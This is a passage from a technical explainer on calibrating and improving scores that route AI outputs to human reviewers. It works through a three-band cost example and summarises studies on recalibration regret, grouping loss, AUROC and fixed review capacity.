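The organisation could leave the understating model's probabilities as they are and recover the $12,000 by lowering its own threshold to 3%, which also selects bands B and C. This looks cheaper than correcting the probabilities.

This works because the model's calibration curve, which plots the true fault rate against the stated probability, always rises. A stated 1% corresponds to a true rate of 2%, 4% to 10%, and 25% to 40%. The true rate therefore crosses α only once, and every output above that point is worth reviewing. Any threshold from 1% up to just below 4% selects the same outputs as α does on the recalibrated scale. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that if the curve never falls, the right threshold on the original scale always removes the calibration regret. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues describe the same adjustment for weather forecasts.

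If the curve falls at any point, a single threshold may not be enough. Suppose the model stated 5% for band A, 4% for band B and 25% for band C, putting A and B in the wrong order. With a single threshold, the organisation couldn't review B without also reviewing A. Its best threshold would select only band C, at a cost of $37,600. Relabelling each band with its true rate would reduce the cost to $25,600.

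Some recalibration methods would not reveal this. Isotonic regression, a popular one, fits the observed faults with a step function that never falls, so here it would merge A and B into one group with a fault rate of 420 / 9,000 = 4.7%, and the organisation would release both. Histogram binning would keep them separate because it replaces the stated probability in each group with that group's observed rate.

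Both remedies require someone to check outputs. To know that 3% is the right threshold, the organisation must know that outputs rated at 4% are faulty more than 5% of the time, and it can only learn that from checked outputs. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore regard the two remedies as equally demanding. Recalibration has the advantage when there is more than one threshold, because the same corrected probabilities work for all of them. An organisation might need several thresholds if, for example, faults are far more serious in some outputs than in others.

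The organisation also has to check a random sample of the outputs it would normally release. With the understating model, reviewers see only band C, so the records from daily work contain nothing about band B, where all the regret is. Checking 100 outputs from band B would cost $400 and find about ten faults, when the break-even number is five. Because the sample is small, there is about a 6% chance that it would contain five faults or fewer and give no reason to review the band.

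### Predicted and actual gains from recalibration

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested the formula on hate speech detection. Missing a hateful post damages a platform's reputation, and removing a harmless one loses the platform content and eventually users. They ran six pretrained detectors on 14 datasets and tried 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. For every combination, they estimated the calibration curve from 15 groups of equal size and used the formula to predict the gain from recalibration. Then they recalibrated the detector with isotonic regression and measured the actual gain.

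The predictions accounted for 88% of the variation in the actual gains (r² = 0.88). For all five recalibration methods in the study, the ECE and three other measures of the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies predicted the gain very poorly. A badly calibrated detector, like the overstating model, can still put every group on the right side of the threshold.

The high correlation is unsurprising, because the formula is a theorem and would predict the gain exactly if the true calibration curve were known. The experiment shows that 15 groups can give a good enough estimate of the curve. The failure of the ECE is the more useful finding, since people use it to decide which models need work. The numbers generalize only to a limited extent. The researchers chose the costs to cover a range of thresholds, not to match any platform's accounts, and three of the datasets are combinations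 of others, so the 14 are not independent tests.

The study also compared recalibration methods. Isotonic regression, which has been in use since 2002 and has no settings to tune, gave larger gains than two methods of similar age, Platt scaling and histogram binning, and two newer ones, Scaling-Binning and Meta-Cal. It was also at least ten times as fast as the others. Perez-Lebel and colleagues conclude that better recalibration methods often don't lead to better decisions, and that effort should go into reducing the grouping regret, which recalibration can't reduce. An organisation that has already applied isotonic regression to enough checked outputs probably has little to gain from a more elaborate method, unless its calibration curve slopes downward somewhere.

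They also found that miscalibration was less likely to cause regret when the threshold was close to the base rate. This makes sense for a model that exaggerates in both directions, with high risks too high and low risks too low, because it moves probabilities away from the base rate and seldom across it. The understating model underestimates every risk, so a 5% threshold is no safer for being fairly close to the base rate of 8.2%.

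### Many users, one probability

So far the case for recalibrating depends on a particular α. There is also a case for calibration for its own sake, which is strongest when a score's producers don't know who will use it. For example, a company that sells a monitoring model to hundreds of customers cannot check the regret at each customer's cost ratio.

If the stated probability for any group is wrong, the error hurts some user. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove this by choosing a user whose α is halfway between p and c, for whom the formula gives a regret of L × |c − p| / 2 per output. Only a perfectly calibrated score has zero regret for everyone. The overstating model assigns 30% to band B, where the true rate is 10%, so the halfway user has a cost ratio of 0.20 and pays $16 for a review. This user would review bands B and C at a total cost of $73,600, compared with $49,600 using calibrated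 probabilities. Without any score, the user could have reviewed nothing and lost $65,600, so using the model's score costs this user $8,000 more than having no score.

Medical researchers who study this kind of harm measure a risk model by its net benefit, which counts the patients doctors rightly treat on the model's advice and subtracts a fraction of those they treat needlessly. The fraction is t/(1 − t), where t is the risk at which a patient would opt for treatment. For reviews, t is α. At a threshold of 5%, the calibrated score has a net benefit of 0.0526 per output, and the understating model has 0.0368. The difference comes to about 158 extra faults caught per batch. Each is worth $76 (the loss avoided minus the price of the review), so together they are worth the same $12,000.

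Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, used simulated data to examine how different types of miscalibration affect net benefit. In their examples, miscalibration made treatment decisions worse, as theory predicts. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (2026) reviews the two ways a model can become harmful. A model that overestimates risks can do worse than treating nobody, which is more likely at thresholds above the base rate. The customer with the $16 review is an example. When the threshold is below the base rate, a model that underestimates risks can do worse than treating everybody. At $4 a review, following the understating model is still slightly better than reviewing everything, which costs $40,000. At $3.60, following the model costs $37,200, while reviewing every output costs $36,000. The paper adds that these patterns may not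 appear in a given sample and can also appear by chance, so a poor result on a small test set doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated.

A single clinic with a known threshold needs much less than full calibration. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (2021) proves that if a score rises with the true risk and is calibrated at the clinic's threshold, no relabelling can improve its net benefit there. Errors elsewhere on the scale matter only to clinics that use a different threshold.

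*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) defines a measure for forecasts whose users are unknown, the calibration decision loss. It is the most that any user could gain from having the forecasts recalibrated, across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, a forecaster states a 40% chance of rain on half of the days and 60% on the rest, but it rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. The ECE is 0.2. Somebody who carries an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing, because each forecast is on the same side of 50% as the true frequency. But somebody with a threshold of 30% would carry one on the 40% days, when the true 20% chance of rain is too low to justify it, so the calibration decision loss is above zero.

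Hu and Wu prove that their measure is at least the square of the ECE and at most twice the ECE. The upper bound for reviews doesn't have the factor of two because the costs of the two possible mistakes add up to a different total. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella loses one point for either mistake, so the total is two points. For a review, the two mistakes cost C and L − C, so the total is L.

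For practical purposes, the measure is close to the calibration regret of the user who has the most to lose. Bairaktari and colleagues restate a result of Hu and Wu that the measure is between one and two times the largest regret at any single threshold. With a loss of $80, the understating model is worst for a user who pays $3.20 for a review and loses $14,400 a batch. The overstating model is worst for a user who pays just under $24 and loses almost $48,000. A vendor that doesn't know its customers would be right to recalibrate the overstating model first, although the organisation in the example would not benefit from the correction.

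The worst case is harder to measure than to define. Bairaktari and colleagues show that no finite sample gives a usable estimate of the calibration decision loss when the stated probabilities can take any value. Their example is a perfectly calibrated score whose probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. Each exact probability occurs only once in a sample, so its observed frequency is either 0 or 1. The measured loss is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample, even though the true loss is zero. They instead measure the loss after rounding the probabilities, with fewer groups when the error is large. The estimation error then shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size. An organisation that applies the regret formula to raw scores with ten decimal places will have the same problem as the unrounded example.

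Some other measures of calibration are easy to estimate because they barely change when the stated probabilities shift slightly, but they can be low even when the forecasts lead to bad decisions. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster who states a 50.01% chance of rain on days when it never rains and 49.99% on days when it always does. Moving every forecast by a hundredth of a percentage point would make it 50%, which is perfectly calibrated, so the "smooth" calibration error is only about 0.01%. But someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% would carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every wet one. The ECE for the same forecasts is about 50%. The example is extreme, but it shows why a reported calibration error is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

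### Combining two calibrated reports

Miscalibration can also arise outside the model, when an organisation combines the probabilities from two perfectly calibrated monitors in the wrong way. Tammet and colleagues simulated this error for the decision to review an answer or release it.

In one of their simulated settings, half of the answers are faulty and each monitor has its own independent evidence, so the correct rule is to multiply the odds. If both monitors report an 80% chance of a fault, each report gives odds of 4 to 1, and the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. Averaging the reports gives 80%, which is too low because it ignores the agreement between two independent sources. At a cost ratio of 0.2, averaging led to an avoidable expense (spending beyond what perfect foresight would need) of 0.182 of the loss per answer, compared with a minimum possible of 0.165. With a loss of $80,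 the difference would be about $1.36 per answer. At a cost ratio of 0.5 there was no difference, because both rules put the combined probability above one half exactly when the two reported probabilities add up to more than one.

Multiplying odds can also give the wrong answer. If a question has two equally likely meanings and each report gives the probability for one of them, the correct probability is the average of the reports. For reports of 30% and 80%, the average is 55%, but multiplying the odds gives 63%. Figures like these come from simulations in which the researchers know how the reports arise. The simulations don't cover how to work that out from data, so an organisation would have to check the combined probabilities against a sample of reviewed outputs.

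The danger is greater when faults are rare. If two reports start from the same base rate, multiplying their odds counts it twice. Tammet and colleagues correct this by dividing the product by the odds of the base rate. Suppose two independent monitors in the running example each report 10% for an output. Each report is weak evidence of a fault, because 10% is slightly above the base rate of 8.2%. The combined probability is 12% with the correction and 1.2% without it. Without the correction, the organisation would release an output that it should review, at an average extra cost of $5.71, even though either monitor alone would have sent it to a reviewer.

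Recalibrating the combined figure would fix most such errors, but averaging may already have lost some information. If half of the answers are faulty, the correct probability is 90% for reports of 50% and 90%, and 84% for two reports of 70%. Both pairs average 70%, so recalibrating the average would give them the same probability.

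## What better resolution is worth

After recalibrating its score, the organisation in the running example spends $25,600 a batch, compared with the $3,280 it would spend with perfect foresight. Better labels for the three bands can't reduce this $22,320 gap, because the organisation already makes the best decision for each band as a whole. To save more, it has to tell apart outputs that now share a band.

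Grouping regret is the extra cost of making one decision for outputs whose true fault probabilities differ. Perez-Lebel and colleagues define it as the difference in cost between acting on the recalibrated score and acting on each output's true fault probability, given everything observable about that output. If the text determines whether an output is faulty, as it does when the possible fault is an arithmetic error, the true probability is 0 or 1. If all outputs were like that, the whole $22,320 would be grouping regret. But some faults depend on things nobody can observe in advance, such as which of two meanings a customer had in mind, and no score can remove the part of the cost that comes from those faults.

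### Splitting band B

Suppose the organisation finds a signal, such as whether an answer quotes a source document, that divides band B into two halves of 1,500 outputs each. If the halves have fault rates of 3% and 17%, the first is below the 5% threshold and no longer needs reviewing. Releasing it costs 1,500 × 0.03 × $80 = $3,600, while reviewing it costs $6,000, so the organisation saves $2,400 a batch. If the fault rates are 7% and 13%, both are above the threshold, so the organisation still reviews all 3,000 outputs and the signal saves no money.

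Let d be the distance of each half from the band's average of 10%. For any d above 0.05,

saving = 1,500 × $80 × (d − 0.05)

and for any smaller d the saving is zero. The largest possible d is 0.10, at which the lower half contains no faults and the organisation saves all $6,000 of its reviews.

A signal that picked out every fault would save $9,120 in band A, $10,800 in band B and $2,400 in band C. In band A the gain comes from catching 120 faults that the organisation now releases, which saves $76 each after the cost of the review. In the other two bands it comes from not reviewing sound outputs, 2,700 in B and 600 in C. Sorting band C further would save the least, even though that band supplies four fifths of the resolution term in the Brier score.

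Splitting a band into groups of unequal size can save money even when splitting it in half doesn't. Dividing band A into halves with fault rates of 0% and 4% wouldn't change which outputs are reviewed. But if a signal isolated 600 outputs with a fault rate of 11% and left 5,400 with 1%, reviewing the 600 would cost $2,400 and prevent $5,280 of losses.

Signals are also easier to find in band B than in band A, because reviewers already check every output in B. After one batch, the records for the lower half would show about 45 faults in 1,500 outputs. The 95% confidence interval for the fault rate would be roughly 2% to 4%, which excludes the threshold. The organisation has no such records for band A unless it has a random sample reviewed. In either band, it should test a promising signal on a fresh batch, since anyone who tries dozens of signals will find some that look good by chance.

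### Bounds on grouping regret

Nobody knows the true fault probability of each output, so nobody can calculate grouping regret exactly. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that it lies between two bounds that depend on the threshold α, the group's recalibrated fault rate c, and the variance V of the true fault probabilities within the group. V is the average squared distance of those probabilities from c, and the paper calls it the grouping loss. With the costs of a review, the bounds per output are:

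- Lower bound: L × (V − V₀), or zero if V is smaller than V₀. Here V₀ is (1 − c) × (c − α) if c is above α, and c × (α − c) if it is below.
- Upper bound: (L / 2) × (√(V + (c − α)²) − |c − α|).

V₀ is the largest variance a group can have while all its outputs stay on the same side of the threshold. For band B it is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The band would reach that variance if about 158 of its outputs were certain to be faulty and the other 2,842 each had a fault probability of exactly 5%. Such a band is very mixed, but no policy would be cheaper than reviewing all of it. If the variance is above 0.045, some outputs must be below the threshold, and reviewing them wastes money.

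The next table applies the bounds to four ways in which band B could be mixed.

| Hidden make-up of band B | V | Lower bound | Actual regret | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves at 7% and 13% | 0.0009 | $0 | $0 | $997 |
| Halves at 3% and 17% | 0.0049 | $0 | $2,400 | $4,323 |
| Halves at 0% and 20% | 0.0100 | $0 | $6,000 | $7,416 |
| 300 certain faults, 2,700 certainly sound | 0.0900 | $10,800 | $10,800 | $30,497 |

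The upper bound in the last row is almost three times the actual regret. The paper shows that the bound is attainable for every c and V when α is 0.5, but review thresholds are usually much lower, and a simpler limit is then more useful. Reviewing a sound output wastes $4, and band B contains 2,700 sound outputs, so the band's grouping regret can't exceed $10,800, however mixed the band is.

Grouping regret is largest when a group's recalibrated fault rate is close to the threshold. V₀ is zero when c equals α, so any mixture costs money. The 7% and 13% halves of band B are each three points from the band's average, but separating them is worth nothing. If the average were 5%, halves three points from it would have fault rates of 2% and 8%. The organisation would release the first and review the second, saving $1.20 per output, or $3,600 for 3,000 outputs, which equals the upper bound.

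Near the threshold, a calibration error therefore tends to cause little regret, because reviewing and releasing have almost the same expected cost, but a hidden mixture can cause a lot. Far from the threshold, a small mixture is harmless, while a calibration error large enough to reverse the decision causes a lot of regret. An organisation looking for new signals should start with the groups whose fault rates are nearest its cost ratio, which are not usually the groups with the most faults.

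### Predicting the gain from a better model

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested whether an estimate of grouping regret could show in advance which models were worth improving. They used the hate speech detectors and datasets from their recalibration experiment. To estimate V, they divided the posts in each score group into regions of similar content and measured how much the rate of hate speech differed between regions. They took the midpoint of the two bounds as their prediction, and compared it with the gain that each of four methods brought on top of isotonic recalibration:

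- Fine-tuning retrained the last layer of the detector on the new dataset.
- Two versions of stacking trained a second model, either a random forest or boosted decision trees, on the detector's output together with its internal representation of the post.
- A method of their own, grouping loss adaptive recalibration (GLAR), recalibrated each score group separately in each content region.

The predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the gains (r² of about 0.5). ECE, the Brier score, AUROC and the other common measures accounted for at most a tenth. The sum of the two estimated regrets predicted the total gain from fine-tuning, including what recalibration alone would have achieved, with an r² of 0.83, compared with 0.6 for calibration regret alone.

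An r² of 0.5 is high enough for ranking candidates for improvement but not for setting a budget. Part of the prediction error is unavoidable because, as the two bounds show, groups with the same V can have very different regrets. The actual gains also tended to exceed the predictions, because regions of similar content capture only some of the variation between posts, which makes the estimate of V too low. A high estimate is therefore stronger evidence that a better model is worthwhile than a low estimate is that it isn't.

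Fine-tuning and stacking gave larger gains than any recalibration method but took much more computation. Stacking with boosted trees took about ten million times as much processor time as isotonic regression, which is extremely fast. If isotonic regression took a millisecond, the boosted trees would take just under three hours, which many organisations could accept for a model they use every day. GLAR took less computation than either fine-tuning or stacking and gave smaller gains. It reuses the regions from the estimate of V, so an organisation that has already estimated its grouping regret can apply it with no extra computation.

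GLAR covers the general case of splitting band B. It proves that dividing groups more finely never raises the expected cost, provided the organisation knows the fault rate of each new group. In practice, the organisation must estimate those rates from checked outputs, and very small groups give poor estimates.

### Recalibration and the order of outputs

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) approaches the same problem without costs. A selective classifier answers when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains. The paper compares each classifier with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy but accepts all of its correct answers before any of its wrong ones. The gap is the difference between their accuracies at each level of coverage (the share of answers accepted).

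In the running example 91.8% of outputs are sound, so with perfect ordering the organisation could release up to that share with no faults. If it releases only band A, 2% of the released outputs are faulty, which is two percentage points worse than perfect ordering. If it releases bands A and B, 420 of the 9,000 released outputs are faulty, which is 4.7 points worse.

Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is no larger than the sum of five terms:

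- Bayes noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction, because the input doesn't determine the answer.
- Approximation error arises when the model is too limited to learn that best prediction.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong answers at a given coverage, compared with the best selection of the same size.
- Statistical noise comes from measuring accuracy and setting the threshold on a limited sample.
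- A remainder covers imperfect training and differences between the training data and the data the model meets in use.

The sum is only an upper limit, so the terms don't divide the gap into exact shares. One change can also affect several terms. A larger model, for example, often has less approximation error and less ranking error. For an organisation that has already chosen its AI system, ranking error is the term that a better monitoring score can reduce. Lowering approximation error mostly means producing fewer faults, which is valuable but is a separate improvement.

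Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores can correct how many outputs go to reviewers, but it cannot reduce ranking error. If the organisation wants to release 6,000 outputs, it picks the 6,000 with the lowest stated probabilities, and these are the same outputs before and after recalibration. The $12,000 saving from recalibrating the understating model came entirely from reviewing 4,000 outputs instead of 1,000.

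Recalibration can worsen the choice of which outputs to send to reviewers if it creates ties between scores. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning for this reason, since it erases the order within each bin. An organisation that needs the bins for calibration can use the original scores to break ties.

The paper tests the argument on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, with three neural networks of different sizes. For each network the researchers compared four sources of confidence:

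- The first was the network's highest category probability, with no adjustment.
- Temperature scaling applied a one-parameter correction to the same network.
- Self-adaptive training changed the labels of doubtful examples while the network was learning.
- A deep ensemble averaged the probabilities of five networks trained separately.

Temperature scaling consistently lowered the ECE but left the gap almost unchanged. Self-adaptive training improved both slightly. The ensembles reduced the gap most, because five networks often disagree about an image that any one of them would classify confidently, and averaging their predictions moves such images down the confidence ranking. The researchers found the same pattern on two other image sets and in a small test on multiple-choice questions with Gemma 3, an open language model from Google.

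These results are convincing about temperature scaling, which in theory should have almost no effect. They are less informative about what an ensemble is worth to an organisation like the one in the example, because the paper counts every error equally and leaves unequal costs to future work. An ensemble of five also takes about five times as much computing as one model. If it produced the 3% and 17% split of band B, it would save 24 cents per output, so it would be worthwhile only if it cost less than that.

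Rabanser and Papernot also describe a low-compute test of whether a score's ranking can be improved. The test trains a small second model to predict the first model's errors from its internal features. If the second model predicts them clearly better than the first model's own confidence does, the confidence omits information that would improve the ranking. On CIFAR-100, the second model had a large advantage over plain confidence and temperature scaling, but almost none over the ensembles. A negative result is harder to interpret because it covers only one small model and one set of features, and richer inputs might still help.

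### Does calibration harm error detection?

Researchers have disagreed about whether calibration methods help or hinder the detection of errors. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, conclude that most of them are useless or harmful for this purpose. One method they tested is label smoothing, which trains a network toward somewhat less than 100% confidence in the right category. On CIFAR-10, a simpler set of photographs in ten categories, label smoothing cut one network's AUROC for detecting its own errors from 0.908 to 0.819. With focal loss, another training method known to improve calibration, the AUROC was 0.907. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing lowered the same network's AUROC by less, from 0.850 to 0.829.

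Zhu and colleagues explain that many of these methods reduce overconfidence by lowering average confidence to match average accuracy. This can lower confidence in right answers at least as much as in wrong ones, which makes the two harder to tell apart. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), a follow-up, reports the same problem for many methods of detecting inputs unlike the training data.

Rabanser and Papernot contrast this with a 2023 study by Galil and colleagues, who found that temperature scaling can improve a model's choice of which answers to withhold. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different methods. The large losses that Zhu and colleagues measured came from methods that change how a network trains, and a retrained network can rank its answers quite differently. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a network that is already trained, didn't help detect errors in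 Zhu and colleagues' study, and the improvements that Galil and colleagues found were small.

Temperature scaling can have a small effect on the order because a network with many categories has more than one way to be unsure. The method divides all of the network's raw scores by the same number, T, before converting them to probabilities. If T is above 1, the probabilities move closer together. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three categories:

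| | Probabilities at T = 1 | Probabilities at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 58%, 21%, 21% | 41%, 29%, 29% |
| Image 2 | 51%, 46%, 3% | 43%, 41%, 16% |

Before scaling, the network is more confident about image 1. Afterwards it is more confident about image 2, because the two weaker categories for image 1 together gain more probability than the other categories for image 2 do. Such swaps are rare because they require a particular combination of scores, and they don't necessarily improve the order.

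A monitor that estimates whether an output is faulty or sound has only two categories, so its confidence depends on a single difference between two scores. Temperature scaling never changes the order of these confidences, so an organisation can apply it without improving or worsening the monitor's ranking of outputs. The organisation should be more careful when a vendor claims that a newly trained model is "better calibrated", and also ask for the model's AUROC, because retraining can change the ranking.

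### From AUROC to reviews

Yona and colleagues used the simulation described earlier, of a well-calibrated model that is wrong on 25% of questions, to estimate how much better the model would have to rank right answers above wrong ones before it could withhold wrong answers without losing many right ones. They drew confidence scores for 25,000 right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, then used isotonic regression to remove nearly all the calibration error, so that any remaining loss of right answers would come from the overlap. They then raised the confidence threshold until the model gave wrong answers to only 5% of all questions.

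The model then had to withhold 52% of its right answers, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.71. The share was about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

If reviewers check the withheld answers, the right ones aren't lost, but each takes up a review. To reach the target, 20 of the 25 wrong answers in every 100 must go to reviewers, along with any right ones the score can't distinguish from them.

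| AUROC | Right answers reviewed | Wrong answers reviewed | Reviews per 100 answers | Cost at $4 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 39 | 20 | 59 | $236 |
| 0.85 | 21 | 20 | 41 | $164 |
| 0.95 | under 4 | 20 | under 24 | under $96 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 | $80 |

Raising the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 saves 18 reviews per 100 answers, and raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 saves at least another 17. These figures are specific to the two distributions in the simulation, and would differ for other distributions with the same AUROC.

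A 5% target for errors is also different from a 5% threshold for reviews. In the simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, an answer at the cut-off has about an 18% chance of being wrong. Stopping there is the cheapest policy only if a review costs about 18% of what a fault costs. If a review costs $4 and a fault costs $80, the organisation should continue until the chance falls to 5%. It would have reviewed about 99% of the answers by then, so a score of this quality would be worth almost nothing to it with such an error-prone model.

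The AUROC values that Yona and colleagues collected come from older models. In one study, semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when the same question is repeated, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies.

More recent results vary widely between tasks. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) trained a small add-on to estimate whether a language model's answer is right. The add-on's AUROC was 0.88 on 10,541 questions from SQuAD, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its AUROC was about 0.6, with a wide interval (0.5 to 0.7) because there were only 164 answers.

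In the same paper, 81% of the answers were right without any filter. When the system accepted only answers with a confidence above 0.5, 95% of the accepted ones were right, and it kept 76% of all the right answers. Out of 100 answers, it would accept about 65, of which three would be wrong. Reviewers would receive the other 35, of which about 16 would be wrong. The add-on would send five in six errors to reviewers, who would check just over two answers for each error they received.

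The timing of a confidence estimate can matter as much as the model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence both before and after they solved a problem. In mathematics, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.500 beforehand, no better than guessing, and 0.791 afterwards. An organisation that decides which tasks to send to people before the AI attempts them may therefore be using a much worse confidence score than it could get after the attempt.

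A newer or larger model doesn't always rank cases better than a simple one. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranked 200 cases by how likely each was to end in the finding of a violation. Its AUROC was 0.851, and a simple statistical model based on word frequencies reached 0.831, a difference well within the margin of error. The task was to predict outcomes, so the result doesn't show how well GPT-5.5 detects its own mistakes, but it is a reason to try a cheap monitor before paying for an expensive one.

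Yona and colleagues suspect that language models may be fundamentally unable to separate all their errors from what they know. They point to errors that models make with high internal confidence, and to tests for truthfulness that work on one kind of question but fail on another. They also discuss the opposing view that models represent the truth internally and researchers need better ways to read it. The SQuAD result doesn't settle the question, since an answer found in a passage is easier to check than an obscure fact recalled from memory. The limit may be less strict for reviews, though, because the conjecture concerns models working from memory, and a monitor can also look up a source, run the code or compare the output with a customer's file.

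### When a higher AUROC costs more

A higher AUROC does not always mean fewer reviews or fewer faults. The statistician David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s why no single number can guarantee such an improvement. One source of information is at least as good as another for every user, however they weigh reviews against faults, only if someone who had the better source could reproduce the other by merging groups or adding random noise. If neither source can reproduce the other, some users will do better with one and some with the other.

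Splitting the three bands of the running example into finer scores shows both cases. The next table gives the saving per batch compared with the original bands at two review prices, assuming that each score is calibrated.

| Score | AUROC | Resolution term | Saving at $4 a review | Saving at $2.40 a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bands | 0.807 | 0.0125 | – | – |
| B split into 7% and 13% | 0.816 | 0.0128 | $0 | $0 |
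| B split into 3% and 17% | 0.828 | 0.0140 | $2,400 | $0 |
| A split into 0% and 4% | 0.831 | 0.0128 | $0 | $2,400 |

Every split is at least as good as the original bands for every user, because anyone can merge the two halves again. But nobody can recover the 3% and 17% halves of band B from a score that splits only band A, or the halves of band A from a score that splits only band B. The score that splits band A has the highest AUROC, because band A is the largest and splitting it orders many pairs correctly. At $4 a review, though, that score costs the organisation $2,400 more than the one that splits band B. At $2.40 a review, the threshold is 3%, and the score that splits band A costs less.

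When there are only two outcomes, faulty and sound, Blackwell's condition can be checked by comparing ROC curves. A ROC curve plots the share of faults that reviewers would receive against the share of sound outputs they would receive, for every possible threshold. One score is better for every user if its curve is nowhere below the other's. If the curves cross, the score with the higher AUROC (the area under the curve) still has the lower curve in some places. An organisation whose threshold is in one of those places would do worse with that score, as happened in a study of river temperatures described under "What measured comparisons show".

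The image experiments by Zhu and colleagues show signs of such crossings. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, lowered the AUROC for error detection in all four networks they tested on CIFAR-10. But when the threshold was set to accept 95% of a network's correct answers, all four let through a slightly smaller share of their errors with mixup than with ordinary training. In one network, the AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.903, while the share of errors let through fell from 42% to 38%. The differences are small, and some are no larger than the variation between training runs. Even so, a user who set the threshold at that 95% level would have no reason to prefer the network with the higher AUROC.

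## When review capacity is fixed

The organisation in the running example has so far paid for a review whenever it was worth the cost. Many organisations can't do this because they have a fixed number of reviewers, each of whom can check only so many outputs a day. Staffing then sets the number of reviews, and the score determines only which outputs get reviewed.

Reviewing an output with fault probability q saves q × L − C on average. When the number of reviews is fixed, the cheapest policy is to review the outputs with the largest expected savings first, and stop when the reviews run out or the next one would cost more than it saves. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove this in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, assuming that the saving from one review doesn't depend on the others. That assumption can fail. If 50 outputs repeat the same wrong price from a template, the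 first review may expose all 50, and a policy that ranks each output separately would waste the other 49 reviews.

### The value of one more review

In the running example, the first 1,000 reviews go to band C. Each costs $4 and prevents an average loss of $32, so it saves $28. The next 3,000 go to band B and save $4 each. Any further reviews go to band A, where each costs $2.40 more than it saves. The total cost of a batch falls from $65,600 with no reviews to $37,600 after 1,000 and $25,600 after 4,000. Reviewing everything would raise it to $40,000. Returns diminish because each review goes to the remaining output where it is expected to save the most.

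A manager deciding whether to hire needs to know the value of the next review, which can be far below the average. At 1,000 reviews a batch, the average review saves a net $28, but the next one would come from band B and save only $4. It would prevent $8 of losses, so hiring at $4 a review is still worthwhile but overtime at $10 is not. If the organisation could manage only 500 reviews, the same overtime would be worthwhile, because each extra review would prevent $32 of losses.

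When a score has many fine levels, the manager can estimate this value well by taking the fault rate among the lowest-ranked outputs reviewed and multiplying it by the loss from a fault. With only three bands, the last output reviewed may be in band C and the next in band B, so it is safer to check a sample from just below the cut-off.

### Recalibration when every review is used

The calibrated, understating and overstating models all rank band C first, so the 1,000 reviews go to band C and the batch costs $37,600 whichever model is used. Recalibrating the understating model therefore saves nothing here, although it saved $12,000 when the organisation could buy as many reviews as it wanted. Using the models' ranking still saves $25,440 compared with reviewing 1,000 outputs picked at random, which would bring the cost of the batch to $63,040.

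In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) found the same pattern in language models used for content moderation. Temperature scaling cut each model's ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but kept the items in the same order, so it couldn't change which ones reviewers saw. ECE also poorly predicted how much reviewers could help. Before scaling, OLMo-2-7B had a lower ECE than Gemma-2-9B (0.127 against 0.168). But when reviewers took the half of the items each model was least confident about, the error rate on the other half was 8.4% for Gemma, compared with 17.3% on all items, and 24.7% for OLMo, compared with about 32%.

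*SIRF* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a model for detecting risky accounts at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, by a factor of three to six. But the share of risky accounts that the model could handle at a given precision didn't change.

Recalibration can still matter if the organisation can use less than its full review capacity. Suppose it can buy up to 2,500 reviews at $4 each and stops when it no longer expects another review to save money. The understating model reports 4% for band B, so a review there appears to lose 80 cents. The organisation would therefore stop after band C, and its total cost would be $37,600. Using all 2,500 reviews would have reduced that to $31,600. An organisation with salaried reviewers avoids this mistake if it keeps them busy, since it pays their wages either way.

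### Resolution at the cut-off

With 2,500 reviews, the organisation can check band C and half of band B. The three-band score doesn't distinguish between outputs in band B, so the organisation picks 1,500 of them at random and misses 150 of the band's 300 faults. Splitting band B into halves with fault rates of 3% and 17% would let it review the riskier half and miss 45. That would lower the cost from $31,600 to $23,200, a saving of $8,400.

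| Capacity | Original bands | B split into 7% and 13% | B split into 3% and 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reviews | $37,600 | $37,600 | $37,600 |
| 2,500 reviews | $31,600 | $28,000 | $23,200 |
| 4,000 reviews | $25,600 | $25,600 | $23,200 (using 2,500) |

When the organisation can review all of band B, the 3% and 17% split saves only $2,400 and the milder split saves nothing. With capacity for 2,500 reviews, even the milder split saves $3,600. Under a fixed capacity, any difference in risk within the group that the cut-off divides is useful, whatever the cost ratio. A signal that separates outputs in band C is useless at this capacity, since reviewers check the whole band anyway.

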